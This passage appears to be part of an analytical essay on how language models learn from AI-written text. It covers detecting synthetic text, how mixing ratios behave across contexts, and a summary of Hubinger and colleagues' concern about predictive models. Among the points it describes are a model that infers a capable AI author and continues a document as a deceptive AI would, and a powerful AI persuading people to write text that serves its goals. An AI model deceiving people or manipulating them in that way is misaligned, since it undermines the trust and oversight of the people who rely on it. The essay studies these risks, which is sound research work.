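A model may also learn about AI from text that other models wrote, especially if it can recognize that text. Recognizing it lowers log loss. Suppose people use a word 70% of the time, models use it 90% of the time, and each wrote half the corpus. A new model that can't tell human and model text apart does best by predicting 80%, with a loss of 0.500 nats. One that can tell them apart predicts 70% in human text and 90% in model text, which lowers its loss to 0.468 nats.

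*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more brackets in human-written papers and more commas in text that a model had revised. A large network can combine many such cues to tell the two apart.

Human text in the corpus gives less protection when a model can recognize synthetic text. Hardt's mixing equation applies separately in each context, so the λ that matters is the synthetic share among passages that look alike. Suppose 30% of a corpus is synthetic, and some telltale phrasing appears in 60% of synthetic passages but only 2% of human ones. The synthetic share is then 93% among passages with the phrasing and 15% among the rest. After ten generations, 47% of the first model's difference from human text would remain in passages with the phrasing, and practically none in the rest.

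Models could therefore still predict human writing accurately while hardly correcting their own style. This may help rare human text survive in passages that look human. But a chatbot usually writes as an AI, and human text would have the least influence on that writing.

A model is unlikely to separate human and AI writing cleanly. People edit model drafts and pick up models' phrases, which blurs the boundary, and a network uses many of the same parameters for both kinds of text. The signs of AI writing also change as developers release new models, and what a model learns about them comes from its predecessors' text rather than its own.

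### Predicting other AIs

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) considers what could go wrong if a very capable model recognized AI-written text. In one example, GPT-3.5 wrote an essay on the future of AI and attributed it at the end to "an AI writer". When the researchers asked for the author right after the title, before any of the essay's text, it answered "Sophia". This suggests the model treated its own text as a sign of AI authorship, though its later training may also have taught it to call itself an AI.

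If a model treats a passage as its own output, any continuation it produces counts as a correct prediction of what it would write. This resembles the case of a corpus without human text, where every model is stable under retraining.

Hubinger and colleagues were more worried about a model predicting other AIs. The better a text is, the more likely an AI wrote it. In 1990, the players of an exceptionally strong chess game were probably human experts, but by 2022 they were almost certainly machines. Suppose a model initially assigns a 1% chance that a highly capable AI wrote a research document, but estimates that such an AI is 1,000 times as likely as a person to produce research that good. Given the quality of the research, it should raise the chance to 91%. If it also predicts that such AIs are deceptive, it may continue the document as a deceptive AI would. It could do this even if its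 training data included nothing written by such an AI, just as a person can imagine one.

Removing AI-written text from the training data might teach a model never to predict an AI author. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because some AI text would remain, nobody knows how to control what a model infers from the absence of such text, and a powerful AI could persuade people to write text that serves its goals.

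Their argument concerns future models that reason carefully about who wrote a text, and the GPT-3.5 example is only weak evidence that current models do this. Further training also gives a chatbot a specific character, so it doesn't have to infer what kind of AI it is. The results from Tice and colleagues suggest that developers could also give a model examples of a well-behaved AI to predict. Hubinger and colleagues had considered a similar approach, prompting a model with a world where safe AI was more likely, but thought this would require knowing how to build safe AI.

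They also discuss whether a model would account for its own influence when making predictions. Pretraining on existing text neither encourages nor discourages this, because the text contains no case where a prediction should have changed the world and failed to. Training therefore does not determine how a model would behave once its predictions do have effects.

A predictor can produce a self-fulfilling prophecy without recognizing itself. John_Maxwell's follow-up to the Predict-O-Matic posts, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes a hypothetical predictor that treats another as always right. The first predictor searches for a plausible story of the future and rejects any in which the second's public forecast turns out wrong, so it may keep revising both the forecast and the later events in its story until they agree. In the comments, John_Maxwell conceded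 that this wouldn't always happen, because a change that makes one part of the story more plausible can make another part less plausible.

The post suggests asking the model for predictions that assume everyone will ignore them. This could work for a single forecast, but it can't undo the influence of earlier predictions on the text the model learned from.
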